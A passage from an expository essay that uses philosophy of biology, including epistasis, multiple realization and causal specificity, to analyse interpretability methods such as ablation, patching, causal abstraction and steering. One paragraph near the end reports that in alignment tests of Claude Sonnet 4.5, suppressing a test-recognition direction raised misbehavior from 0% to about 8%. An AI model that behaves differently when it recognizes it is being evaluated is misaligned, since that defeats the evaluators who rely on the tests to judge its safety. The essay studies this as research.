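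Rushing and Nanda found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the score rose when they ablated a useful head. Part of the repair, possibly 30%, came from a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Removing a head often makes the activations smaller overall, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

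Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They suggest that the compensating parts do not switch on in response to damage but were already working against the ablated part. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured the contribution of other components downstream. For 68 of the 81 they tested, it followed a straight line,

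$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

For 52 of these, the slope $\gamma$ was negative. If "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3, for example, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, though it looks like a backup that switches on when the signal is lost. The slope is roughly the $e$ of the two parts, since it gives the change in one part's contribution when the other's signal goes from absent to normal.

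This is a better explanation than "the model repairs itself", because it predicted the effect of intermediate strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit the lines. It may be incomplete. They studied one task and one position in the text, and the line holds only within the normal range of the signal. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten name-copying circuit heads they could test fit the rule.

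### Finding interactions

Backups are hard to find for the same reason redundant genes are. Gong and colleagues prove that any score that measures components one by one in the intact model can give a perfectly dormant backup the same value as an irrelevant component. Their own method ablates each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect of ablation grows. It ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best intact-model score they tried. But the method works only if researchers already know which components to remove first.

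A second approach is to restore components as well as remove them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) sorts the connections in a circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates, which match the three columns of the table above. Removing connections from a normal run reveals the AND and ADDER gates, and restoring them in a run on an altered prompt reveals the OR and ADDER gates, so comparing the results separates all three. In the language models studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates joined different functions that the task required.

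The effects of removing a part and restoring it can differ greatly. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested one of GPT-2 Small's name mover heads both ways. Replacing its activation in a normal run with one from an altered prompt lowered the task score by 0.294, but putting its normal activation into a run on the altered prompt raised it by 2.575. The difference, −2.281, has the same form as $e$, with the head as one part and everything that bypasses it as the other. For heads that detect the repeated name, removal had the larger effect. Restoring them alone did almost nothing, because later heads also needed their normal input, much as one sweet-pea gene needs the other.

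Interactions between groups of heads can be just as strong. Ablating the 26 heads of the name-copying circuit reduced the margin by about 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model reduced it by only 3.68. No single number describes the contribution of the 118 heads outside the circuit, because they add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is ablated.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the label "backup" covers several kinds of behavior. Ablating the name movers made some of the eight heads more useful, and one went from harming the task to helping. But three of the four heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Different ways of ablating a head may partly explain the contrast with earlier results.

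### When a list of single effects is enough

A list of single-part effects is an adequate explanation when interactions are small for the combinations one wants to explain, on a scale that was not chosen to make them small. It can also be adequate when interactions are large but the context stays fixed. A breeder whose sweet peas all have a working copy of the second gene can explain every white flower by the first, even though $e$ is 1. Waters's principle requires no more than this. The list fails when the context changes, and redundant parts make the failure hard to notice because their entries in the list are zero. For example, an engineer who wanted GPT-2 Small to stop copying names might ablate the three name movers and find that 89% of the margin remained.

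Checking for interactions soon becomes expensive. Testing every combination of $n$ parts takes $2^n$ experiments, and testing all sets of up to $k$ parts takes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} .$$

GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations of any size. The fruit fly's roughly 17,000 genes form about 144 million pairs. *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024) gives a formula for epistasis among any number of genes, which adds and subtracts the trait values for every subset of them. Calculating an interaction among five genes therefore requires 32 measurements, and the result's error is $\sqrt{32}$, or nearly six, times that of a single measurement. Networks have no measurement error on a given prompt, but they have far more than 144 parts if researchers count neurons or features instead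 of heads.

Even when a few effects explain most of the variance, identifying them can take many measurements. According to Park and colleagues, ten separate effects explain 90% of the variance in the antibody dataset with almost no detectable binding, but finding them by random sampling would take more than 16,000 variants. Researchers can shrink the search much more by grouping parts that do the same job. The heads in GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit fall into seven groups by function, which leaves only 128 combinations to test. But researchers have to know what the heads do before they can group them.

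## Whether lower-level detail improves an explanation

Kitcher thought molecular detail adds nothing to the explanation of independent assortment, and Waters thought it makes the explanation deeper. Their dispute is part of a more general one about *multiple realization*, which Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor started in the philosophy of mind in the 1960s. In multiple realization, the same higher-level kind is made of different lower-level things in different cases. Money can be shells, dollars or checks, and perhaps a mind could be made of silicon chips instead of neurons.

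### Putnam's peg and Fodor's laws

Putnam imagined a board with two holes, a round one 1 inch across and a square one 1 inch on each side. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 inch fits through the square hole but not the round one. The diagonal of its face is $\tfrac{15}{16}\sqrt{2} \approx 1.33$ inches, which is too wide for the round hole. Putnam thought that describing every particle in the peg and the board would be at best a "terrible" explanation. He held that this geometric explanation is objectively better because it also covers other rigid pegs and boards of the same size.

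Fodor's version is about laws. If the properties $P$ and $Q$ each have several lower-level forms, as dominance does, then the single law "if $P$ then $Q$" corresponds to several lower-level laws. Fodor accepted that one can derive the single law from these, using bridge principles that list all the forms, but denied that this reduces it. He thought that real laws are about natural kinds, and that a list of unrelated things joined by "or" does not pick out a natural kind.

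Kitcher's argument about PS-processes has a similar form, with pairing and separation as the property that different physical processes can share.

### Sober on breadth and depth

The best-known reply is Sober's *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999), which accuses Putnam of confusing an explanation that gives too much detail with something that fails to explain. Citing the peg's color to explain why it fits would be a mistake, because the color has no effect on the fit. The particles do have an effect, so describing them helps explain the fit even if most people don't want that much detail. Similarly, finding out which ingredients of cigarette smoke cause cancer helps scientists understand why smokers get cancer, and it would do so even if different cigarettes contained different ingredients.

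Sober argues that higher-level explanations are broader and lower-level ones are deeper. Scientists want both, and he thinks no objective rule ranks one above the other. He accepts that unity matters when scientists are deciding which theory to believe, because a unified theory usually predicts better than a disunified one that fits the data about equally well. But Putnam and Fodor assumed that the higher-level and lower-level explanations are both true, and in that case Sober considers how much of the truth to include a matter of taste.

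Detail can also change the probabilities. Suppose that one ingredient of smoke gives people a 20% chance of lung cancer and another gives them 5%, and that 60% of smokers inhale the first and 40% the second. The risk for smokers in general is

$$0.6 \times 20\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 14\% .$$

The 14% figure is correct, but no smoker has that risk once we know which ingredient they inhaled, and the figure would change if manufacturers changed the mixture. Sober adds that the ingredients might cause different tumors that need different treatments.

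Sober replies to Fodor that "water boils above 100°C" can also be written as a long list: it boils at 101°C, or at 102°C, and so on. Water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while the forms of $P$ may work in quite different ways. Sober does not see why this difference should prevent a list from being a law. His reply assumes that the list is complete, so it does not answer Kitcher's objection that a list of actual genes would omit genes that could have existed.

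Some antireductionists say instead that higher-level sciences capture patterns that can't be seen at lower levels. Sober concedes that a list may fail to describe what its members have in common. If someone asks what pineapples and prime numbers share, the answer that each is "a pineapple or a prime number" is a joke. But he thinks describing a pattern is different from explaining it.

This distinction is less convincing for meiosis. Male and female flies hold their chromosome pairs together by partly different means, yet genes on different pairs assort independently in both sexes. The features that the two mechanisms share explain much of why both sexes give the same result.

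Sober keeps one asymmetry between levels. If the physical facts at a given time determine all the higher-level facts at that time, then adding higher-level facts to a full physical description never changes the probability of what happens next. Adding physical facts to a higher-level description often does, as the smoking example shows. Physics is *causally complete* in this sense, and other sciences are not. Most antireductionists accept the premise, so they should accept the conclusion. This does not imply that a physical explanation is always better.

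### Ross on explaining a whole class of cases

Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, objects that Sober asked what explains a single event, such as one person's cancer, when Putnam and Fodor were concerned with types of event. Multiple realization only shows up when one compares several cases.

Suppose we want to explain lung cancer in a whole population. On the account Ross uses, a cause is something that would change the effect if we changed it and kept the background conditions the same. Removing one carcinogen from cigarettes would prevent only some of the cases, because other carcinogens cause the rest. Stopping people from smoking would prevent nearly all of them. Smoking therefore has control of *broad scope* over the disease, and any single carcinogen has control of narrow scope, so the lower-level detail explains too little to answer this question.

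A related standard, *proportionality*, requires a cause to include all the detail that makes a difference to the effect and no more. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was scarlet, since this suggests that it would have ignored crimson. If it pecks only at scarlet, "red" is too vague. Ross argues that once we have chosen what to explain, how well a cause meets these standards is objective.

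A reductionist could answer that a list of all the carcinogens has the same scope as smoking. Ross raises several problems for such lists. Between 75 and 300 mutations can cause retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited form of blindness, and scientists do not explain the disease by listing them. It is also unclear what it would mean to intervene on a list of causes joined by "or". Above all, the list does not explain why such different causes have the same effect.

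The point about intervention is the weakest of these. A filter that removed every carcinogen would intervene on the whole list and prevent these cancers even if people kept smoking. Nobody could predict that from the fact that smoking causes cancer. Reductionists have more trouble explaining why different causes have the same effect, but the explanation need not lie at a high level. The mutations behind retinitis pigmentosa all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina. Biologists call such a meeting point a *final common pathway*, and Ross notes that it may be a molecule, a type of cell or a brain circuit. She concludes that neither strict reductionism nor strict autonomy for higher levels fits biology.

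Sober could accept most of this, since he never claimed that every explanation suits every question. He and Ross still disagree about whether preferring a broader explanation is merely a matter of taste once the question is fixed, and Ross has the better case.

Her standard gives different results for different parts of genetics. The independent separation of chromosome pairs explains independent assortment in both sexes of fly, so this explanation has broader scope than one based on the molecules that hold the pairs together in either sex. But the extra DNA in the starch gene explains every case of wrinkling in Mendel's peas. Kitcher and Waters could therefore both be right about their own examples.

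### Clocks and pizzas

Multiple realization matters for interpretability because researchers hope that what they learn about one network will apply to others. Addition modulo $n$ is a good test because it is simple enough for researchers to study every possible input and train hundreds of networks. Nanda and colleagues had found that small transformers solve it by representing numbers as rotations. But *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could lead it to learn "qualitatively different algorithms" from the same data, or even several at once.

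Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. With $n = 12$, each number is 30° from the next. To add 9 and 5, they proceed as follows:

- The *clock* algorithm adds the angles. The numbers 9 and 5 are at 270° and 150°, which add up to 420°. This is the same as 60°, the position of 2.
- The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points, as if marking the middle of a straight line between them. The midpoint lies at 210°, halfway between the center and the edge. The midpoint for 1 and 1 lies at 30°, which is on the same line through the center, and 1 + 1 is also 2. Each possible sum has its own line, so the lines divide the circle like cuts across a pizza.

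The pizza algorithm has a weakness. The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center, which lies on every line and says nothing about the sum. In general, the distance of the midpoint from the center is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi f (a-b)}{n}\right)\right| ,$$

where $f$, the *frequency*, is the number of times that the numbers $0$ to $n-1$ go around the circle. With $n = 59$ and $f = 1$, two numbers that are 29 apart have a midpoint only 0.03 from the center. At $f = 2$ the same two numbers are next to each other on the circle, and their midpoint is 0.999 from the center. A network that uses several frequencies can therefore cover for the blind spots of each.

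The result seemed to make it harder to generalize from one network to another. If tiny networks learn unrelated algorithms for the same sum, large ones might contain many unrelated circuits for each behavior, as Hull would expect.

### A common algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all follow one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem about a large modulus into problems about its factors. For example, because $91 = 7 \times 13$, one can find $60 + 41$ modulo 91 by working out that the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The only number from 0 to 90 that does both is 10.

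This does not work when $n$ is prime, as 59 is, because there are no smaller factors to use. The networks seem to do something similar but approximate. Each frequency favors a set of candidate answers, and the correct answer is the one that does best across all the sets. In the simplified model that McCracken and colleagues analyze, the score of a candidate $c$ adds up the cosine terms that Nanda and colleagues had found, one for each frequency:

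$$h(c) = \sum_{f} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f\,(c-a-b)}{n}\right).$$

In a small example, $n = 13$, $a = 9$ and $b = 8$, so the correct answer is 4, and the network uses the frequencies 1 and 5.

| Candidate answers | Score from $f=1$ | Score from $f=5$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
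| 0 and 8 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 9 and 12 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 10 and 11 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

With either frequency alone, 4 scores 1 and two other numbers come close at 0.89. With both frequencies combined, 4 is far ahead. The first frequency gives its highest scores to the numbers from 1 to 7, which are close to 4 in the ordinary sense. The second gives its highest scores to the numbers that can be reached from 4 in at most three steps of 5, going around the circle in either direction. McCracken and colleagues call such sets *approximate cosets*.

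They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. If a network picks $m$ frequencies at random, 5 guarantee a 90% chance that the correct answer leads every other by more than $0.1m$ when the modulus $n$ is 59, and 9 do so when the modulus is a hundred times larger. In their experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$ in clock, pizza and plain networks. In many networks, replacing neurons with the sine waves that the theory predicts did not reduce accuracy. When $n$ was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that matched its factors.

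This is strong evidence for the common description, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why networks use so few frequencies, or how many neurons each frequency needs. They also describe their algorithm as a template that leaves the details open, and at this stage they still accepted that clocks and pizzas might implement it with very different circuits. The result fits Kitcher's view because it has one explanation at the higher level and several mechanisms below it.

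### How different the mechanisms are

A later paper by an overlapping group denies even this difference. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied all the neurons that share a frequency together, because single neurons can give a misleading picture. Before its nonlinear step, a typical neuron in the first layer after attention computes

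$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f a}{n} + \phi_L\right) + \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f b}{n} + \phi_R\right).$$

If the two shifts $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal in every neuron of the group, the group retains only the sum of the two points on the circle, so the input pairs together form a disc, the pizza. If the shifts vary independently, the group retains both points, and the input pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A true clock is impossible in either case.

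Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They examined a group of neurons from each network. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each group, and each group formed a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the clock does not occur naturally in practice.

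That conclusion is a little too strong. Some neurons in the supposed clock networks also contain a term that depends directly on $a + b$, as a clock would require. One measure that Zhong and colleagues proposed also still showed a "very strong difference" between the two kinds of network. A fourth design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, does form a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat this as the same solution, because a simple projection turns the torus into a disc.

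The dispute between Kitcher and Waters over whether meiosis is molecularly uniform took a similar course. In both cases, people claimed variety before anyone had compared many examples in detail, and the claim turned out to be exaggerated. Some variety remained, as in the male flies and the torus. Whether it counts as multiple realization depends on how finely one sorts the mechanisms, so it is risky to base a general argument for or against reduction on this variety.

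Ross's advice to fix the question first is more useful. If we want to know why all these networks add correctly, the explanation with the broadest scope is that they score candidates by several frequencies. Explaining why many of them are less confident about numbers that are far apart requires the disc, because a midpoint near its center carries little information. The networks with a torus hardly show this effect, so the lower-level detail explains something that the common algorithm leaves out.

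### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

All of this assumes that researchers can tell which algorithm a network follows. *Causal abstraction* is a formal test of such claims. A researcher chooses an *alignment map*, which translates a network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Let $N_{V \leftarrow v}(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$ after the researcher changes the activations so that variable $V$ has the value $v$, and let $A_{V \leftarrow v}(x)$ be the algorithm's output after the same change. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

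$$N_{V \leftarrow v}(x) = A_{V \leftarrow v}(x)$$

for every input and every change to its variables. In practice researchers take $v$ from a second input and count how often the two sides agree, which is the accuracy score that Millière and Buckner describe. Kitcher might welcome the test, because a network can pass it whatever its exact weights are.

The difficulty is that a network can appear to implement several algorithms at once. Suppose that a network receives three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One algorithm first checks whether $a$ and $b$ differ, then combines the result with $c$. Another first checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ, then combines the result with $a$. Suppose also that the network's first layer only copies the three bits and later layers compute the output.

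1. To test the first algorithm, describe the layer by $p$, $b$ and $c$, where $p$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ. Nothing is lost, since $p$ and $b$ together determine $a$.
2. Changing $p$ while keeping $b$ and $c$ means flipping $a$. This flips the output, exactly as the algorithm predicts, so the algorithm scores 100%.
3. The second algorithm also scores 100%, by the same reasoning with $b$ and $c$ in place of $a$ and $b$.

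Yet the alignment map compared the bits, not the layer. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved much more generally that, under certain conditions, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network if the alignment map is unrestricted. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. A powerful enough map can then recover the input and work out whatever the algorithm needs. They even found maps with perfect scores for the task of copying the right name in language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

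The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to one or a few directions in the space of activations. This rules out the example with bits, because no direction in the copied layer separates the cases where $a$ and $b$ differ from those where they match. But the remedy relies on networks representing things linearly, which they may not always do. It also doesn't guarantee a single answer, because if the network adds three ordinary numbers instead, "add $a$ and $b$ first" and "add $b$ and $c$ first" both pass with linear maps.

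*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports the same problem in trained networks small enough for Maxime Méloux and colleagues to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit one network. It is not yet clear how far this applies to large models, where no one can list the candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict and control a network. This is fair for some purposes, but two explanations that agree on every input tested so far may disagree on new ones.

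Researchers can often narrow the choice by testing more layers. If the second layer of the three-bit network contains only $c$ and the result of comparing $a$ with $b$, nobody can recover the comparison of $b$ with $c$ from it, so the second algorithm fails there. If the network computes the answer directly from the copied bits, neither algorithm describes its steps.

Sober's distinction between accepting a theory and explaining with it helps here. Kitcher may be right that, once we know which algorithm a network follows, a list of its weights would not improve the explanation. But an algorithm that fits the network's behavior may not be the one the network follows, so researchers need the lower-level detail as evidence even when they leave it out of the explanation.

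## Which causes deserve to be singled out

Every explanation leaves out most of the causes of what it explains. A wrinkled pea needs water, sunlight and thousands of working genes, but a geneticist who explains the wrinkles mentions only an insertion in a starch gene. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill denied that there was any scientific basis for calling one factor the cause and the others mere conditions. If he was right, the Morgan school's interest in genes was only a preference, and an interpretability researcher who claims to have found "the" component behind an answer is also expressing a preference.

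### The parity thesis

The best-known version of Mill's challenge in biology comes from *developmental systems theory*, whose proponents include Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray. They hold that an organism develops through the interaction of many resources, including its genes, the structures in its cells and its surroundings. According to their *parity thesis*, genes have no special standing among these resources. They object to the idea that genes direct development by supplying a "program" or "blueprint" that everything else just carries out. The thesis is compatible with genes being important and DNA being chemically unusual.

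Dupré's *It Is Not Possible to Reduce Biological Explanations to Explanations in Chemistry* applies the same reasoning to information. In information theory, a source carries information about a target if learning the source's state reduces uncertainty about the target. A genome carries information about a cell's proteins only if the machinery that transcribes it works. But we can equally treat the genome as the fixed channel, in which case the machinery carries information about the same proteins.

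*Causal selection in context* (2025) explains that "parity" has several meanings. The philosopher Ulrich Stegmann uses "Millean parity" for the sweeping claim that causes do not differ as causes. Griffiths has defended a narrower thesis about information. He, Oyama and Gray have also described parity as the view that "genes and environment" is only one way of dividing the causes of development, useful for some purposes and not for others. In the most influential reply, Waters argues against Millean parity, so his argument could succeed without refuting the milder claims.

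### Actual and potential difference makers

In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) set out to solve Mill's puzzle and to show that genes are not on a par with other causes. He considers a population whose members differ in some effect. An *actual difference maker* is a cause that also varies among the members and whose variation accounts for at least some of the variation in the effect. A *potential difference maker* would change the effect if it varied, but is the same throughout the population.

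RNA synthesis in bacteria is a clear case. The enzyme RNA polymerase makes all of a bacterium's RNA molecules, which have many different sequences. Altering the enzyme could change the molecules, but in a normal cell it hardly varies. The sequences differ because the enzyme uses different stretches of DNA as templates. DNA is therefore an actual difference maker for RNA sequence, while the polymerase is only a potential one. This distinction is a fact about the cell and doesn't depend on what biologists are interested in.

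In plants and animals, cells also splice RNA, and different splicing factors can produce different molecules from the same DNA. Waters accepted that DNA is then only one actual difference maker among several. The fruit-fly gene *Dscam1* is an extreme example. It has four groups of alternative exons, with 12, 48, 33 and 2 members, and a finished RNA contains one exon from each group, which allows 38,016 different RNAs. The neurons of a single fly have practically the same DNA, so splicing causes any differences among their *Dscam1* RNAs.

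Whether a cause is an actual difference maker depends on the population. Phenylketonuria (PKU) is an inherited disease in which mutations in the *PAH* gene prevent the body from breaking down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food. Untreated PKU causes severe cognitive impairment. The mutations explain who gets ill in a population where everyone eats ordinary food, but if everyone has the same mutations and their diets differ, the explanation is how much phenylalanine each person eats.

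*How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* defends Waters by pointing out that he allows laboratory populations as well as natural ones. Geneticists need this allowance because they often study populations they have created. But in creating a population, they also partly decide what its actual difference makers will be. Bridges's flies differed at the purple and vestigial loci because he had chosen their parents to produce that difference.

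Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, grants that researchers may have good reasons to focus on genes but denies that Waters's distinction defeats the parity thesis. He seems right that the distinction gives genes no general privilege, since splicing factors and diets can be actual difference makers too. But Waters still has an answer to Mill, because once someone has chosen a population and an effect, the facts determine which causes vary and which of them account for the differences.

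### How finely a cause controls its effect

When several causes vary, one may still control the effect more finely than the others. A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, but the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial selects among many stations. In 2010 the philosopher James Woodward called this property *causal specificity*. A cause is highly specific if it has many possible states and each leads to a different state of the effect, or nearly so. Waters had argued that DNA is both causally specific and an actual difference maker.

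Griffiths and colleagues proposed a way to measure specificity in 2015, using information theory. Suppose that an experimenter sets a cause $C$ to various values and records the effect $E$. The specificity is

$$I(\hat{C};E) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat{C}), \qquad H(E) = -\sum_e p(e)\log_2 p(e).$$

Here $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about the effect before one knows the cause's setting, and $H(E \mid \hat{C})$ is the average uncertainty left once one knows it. The hat means that the experimenter sets the cause instead of observing it. Without this condition, a barometer would count as a specific cause of the weather. The table gives the result for some simple devices.

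| Device | How often each setting occurs | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Switch with two outcomes | Equally often | 1 bit |
| Eight-position dial, each position with its own outcome | Equally often | 3 bits |
| Eight-position dial, each outcome shared by two positions | Equally often | 2 bits |
| Eight-position dial, each position with its own outcome | One position 90% of the time, the others equally often | 0.75 bits |

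The full dial gets 3 bits because it has eight equally likely outcomes and $\log_2 8 = 3$. If the dial stays at one position 90% of the time, it scores less than the switch, even though its wiring has not changed. Weighting every setting equally measures what a cause could do, while weighting the settings by how often they occur measures what it does in a given population.

The same distinction helps in assessing Dupré's argument. Suppose that a bacterium transcribes 4,000 different genes equally often. The choice of template then accounts for $\log_2 4000$, or about 12 bits, of the variation in RNA sequence, and the polymerase accounts for none if it is the same every time. The machinery could carry information, as Dupré says, but only if it varied. In a fly's neurons, by contrast, splicing would account for up to 15.2 bits of the variation in *Dscam1* RNA, and the DNA would account for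 practically none.

In 2013, Griffiths and Karola Stotz drew the broader conclusion that specificity is distributed among many causes. Cells rarely change their DNA sequence to get a different product. Instead, they combine regulatory factors, some of which respond to signals from outside the cell. For example, if 15 factors each independently determined whether one exon was included, together they could select any of 32,768 products. *Causal selection in context* objects that this does not make each factor specific in Woodward's sense. In the example, each factor is a switch worth 1 bit, and only the combination gives fine control. The objection is correct, but it also weakens Waters's position by implying that there is often no single specific cause to pick out.

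### Normal variation and the meaning of "specificity"

Other parts of the cell can look as specific as DNA if we allow strange enough interventions. Cells use about 20 enzymes to attach amino acids to the small RNA molecules that match them with codons. In principle, someone could redesign these enzymes so that the amino acids exchanged places in the genetic code. There are $20!$ (about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$) ways to do this, so the enzymes could have up to 61 bits of control over the protein that a cell makes from a single gene. But a cell with a scrambled code would make nearly all its proteins incorrectly and die.

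In 2017, Marcel Weber proposed counting only biologically normal variation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that genes are then the most specific causes of RNA and protein sequences, provided that specificity is defined in Woodward's original way rather than the informational one. The restriction sensibly excludes the scrambled code, but it still allows splicing, which varies in healthy cells. Ranking DNA above splicing requires comparing DNA across many genes or organisms, so the choice of population matters here too.

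Two other philosophers, Pierrick Bourrat and María Ferreira Ruiz, argue that people in this debate have used "specificity" ambiguously. Woodward described two kinds, fine-grained control and how closely a relationship comes to "one cause, one effect". A switch that controls only one lamp is specific in the second sense but gives coarse control. A tuning dial that also changed the volume would give fine control but have more than one effect. Biochemists use the word in a third sense, for an enzyme that acts on only one substance. An argument that DNA is specific in one of these senses does not show that it is specific in the others.

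### Why the argument stops at proteins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if Waters and Weber are right about RNA and protein sequences, this would support only the basic theory of molecular genetics, which is about how DNA determines those sequences. It would not support the larger claim that genes direct development, which many critics of gene-centered biology were attacking. Many further steps lie between a protein and a trait, and fine differences at the start may be lost or swamped along the way.

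Some genes that matter greatly for traits work like switches. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) addresses the puzzle of how a simple switch, such as the presence of one protein, can trigger the formation of an entire body part. Biologists call such a cause *permissive*, in contrast with an *instructive* cause, which determines what forms. The fly gene *eyeless* appears to be permissive. In Gehring's experiment it was either on or off in a given tissue, so it could account for at most 1 bit of the difference between an eye and no eye.

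Environmental causes can be very specific. *Causal selection in context* describes experiments in which Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea raised wood frog tadpoles with different levels of danger from predatory beetles. They varied either the number of predators or the amount of prey the predators ate. As the danger rose in small steps, several measures of the tadpoles' bodies changed in small steps too. Predator density is therefore a specific difference maker for body size in Woodward's sense, although variation in food could blur the relationship in the wild.

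PKU is a harder case for Waters, because biologists prefer the less specific cause. Symptoms worsen by small degrees as a patient eats more phenylalanine, whereas different *PAH* mutations, according to *Causal selection in context*, are a much poorer guide to severity. Yet biologists call PKU a genetic disease. The preprint also cites Huntington's disease as having a non-specific genetic cause, because a person either has the mutation or does not. That example is less convincing, because the number of CAG repeats varies and affects the course of the disease as well as whether a person has it.

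Specificity may not explain why biologists concentrate on genes. The biologist Günter Wagner gave a practical reason in 2004, which the encyclopedia quotes. Decades of work have produced powerful ways to manipulate genes, and scientists are now benefiting from that work. *Causal selection in context* uses this against Ross's view that the choice of cause is objective once scientists have fixed their aims. It argues that scientists tend to set goals their existing methods can reach, so their aims are not independent of their methods. This is a plausible description of how research works, but it doesn't undermine Ross's point about any particular question, because a gene can still fail to explain what geneticists hoped it would.

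### Patching finds what differs between two prompts

These philosophers were writing about organisms, but their distinctions also clarify what experiments on neural networks can show. Suppose that a researcher patches the activation $h_k$ of one component from prompt $B$ into a run on prompt $A$. If $f$ is the score of some answer, the effect is

$$\Delta_k = f\big(A;\ h_k \leftarrow h_k(B)\big) - f(A).$$

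If the component has the same activation on both prompts, the replacement changes nothing and $\Delta_k$ is zero, however much the model's output depends on that component. Patching therefore finds actual difference makers in a population of two prompts. Like RNA polymerase, a component that both answers depend on equally is a cause but not an actual difference maker.

The choice of prompts can make the same component look crucial or irrelevant. Patching between the prompts about the capitals of France and Italy can find components that represent the country, but not those that represent the request for a capital. If the second prompt is "the currency of France is" instead, patching can find components that represent what is being asked for, but it may miss those that represent France. Both results would be correct, because they explain different contrasts.

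Ablation can reveal some components that patching misses, because it gives them a value that neither prompt produced. It therefore tests for potential difference makers, though it may miss redundant parts, whose removal may have little effect. It also raises Weber's question about normal variation. An activation of zero may never occur when the model processes real text, in which case the damage may reveal as little about normal operation as scrambling the genetic code would reveal about a living cell. Copying an activation from another real prompt at least gives the component a value it can normally have, though that value may not fit with the other activations.

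### Steering shows control, which may be coarse

Successful steering shows that an activation can control the output, but not how finely. Lindsey and colleagues got a model to answer "Sacramento" by replacing Texas features with California ones. If the same procedure produced the right capital for all 50 states, the choice of state would carry $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6, bits of information about the output. If every replacement produced "Sacramento", the choice would carry no information, and the researchers would have found a way to produce one answer instead of a place where the model represents states.

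Varying the strength of steering does not by itself give fine control. Suppose a researcher tries eight strengths of a "refusal" direction, and the model answers normally at the five weakest and refuses at the three strongest. With only two outcomes, the specificity is at most 1 bit, and here it is 0.95 bits. The direction may trigger a refusal as *eyeless* triggers an eye, while other parts of the network determine the refusal's content.

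Specificity has little to do with importance, as the alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrate. Subtracting the test-recognition direction raised misbehavior from 0% to about 8%, a result that mattered a great deal for judging the model's safety. If researchers subtracted the direction in half of the tests, the overall rate would be 4%, and knowing whether they had subtracted it would reduce the uncertainty about a test's outcome from 0.242 to 0.201 bits. The specificity is therefore only about 0.04 bits, far less than that of an ordinary light switch.

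"One cause, one effect" is also worth testing, because a direction that increases misbehavior might do so by making the model less coherent in general. Researchers can check for this by measuring unrelated abilities and by adding random directions of the same size. If random directions raise the rate of misbehavior just as much, the original direction's supposed meaning probably has little to do with the increase.

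Even a clean result may not identify the parts that the model normally uses. Several directions may overlap enough to change the model's behavior in the same way, just as several drugs can lower a patient's blood pressure. To learn which direction accounts for the model's ordinary behavior, researchers also have to show that it varies across ordinary prompts and that this variation explains differences in what the model does.

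## How methods of decomposition bias what is found

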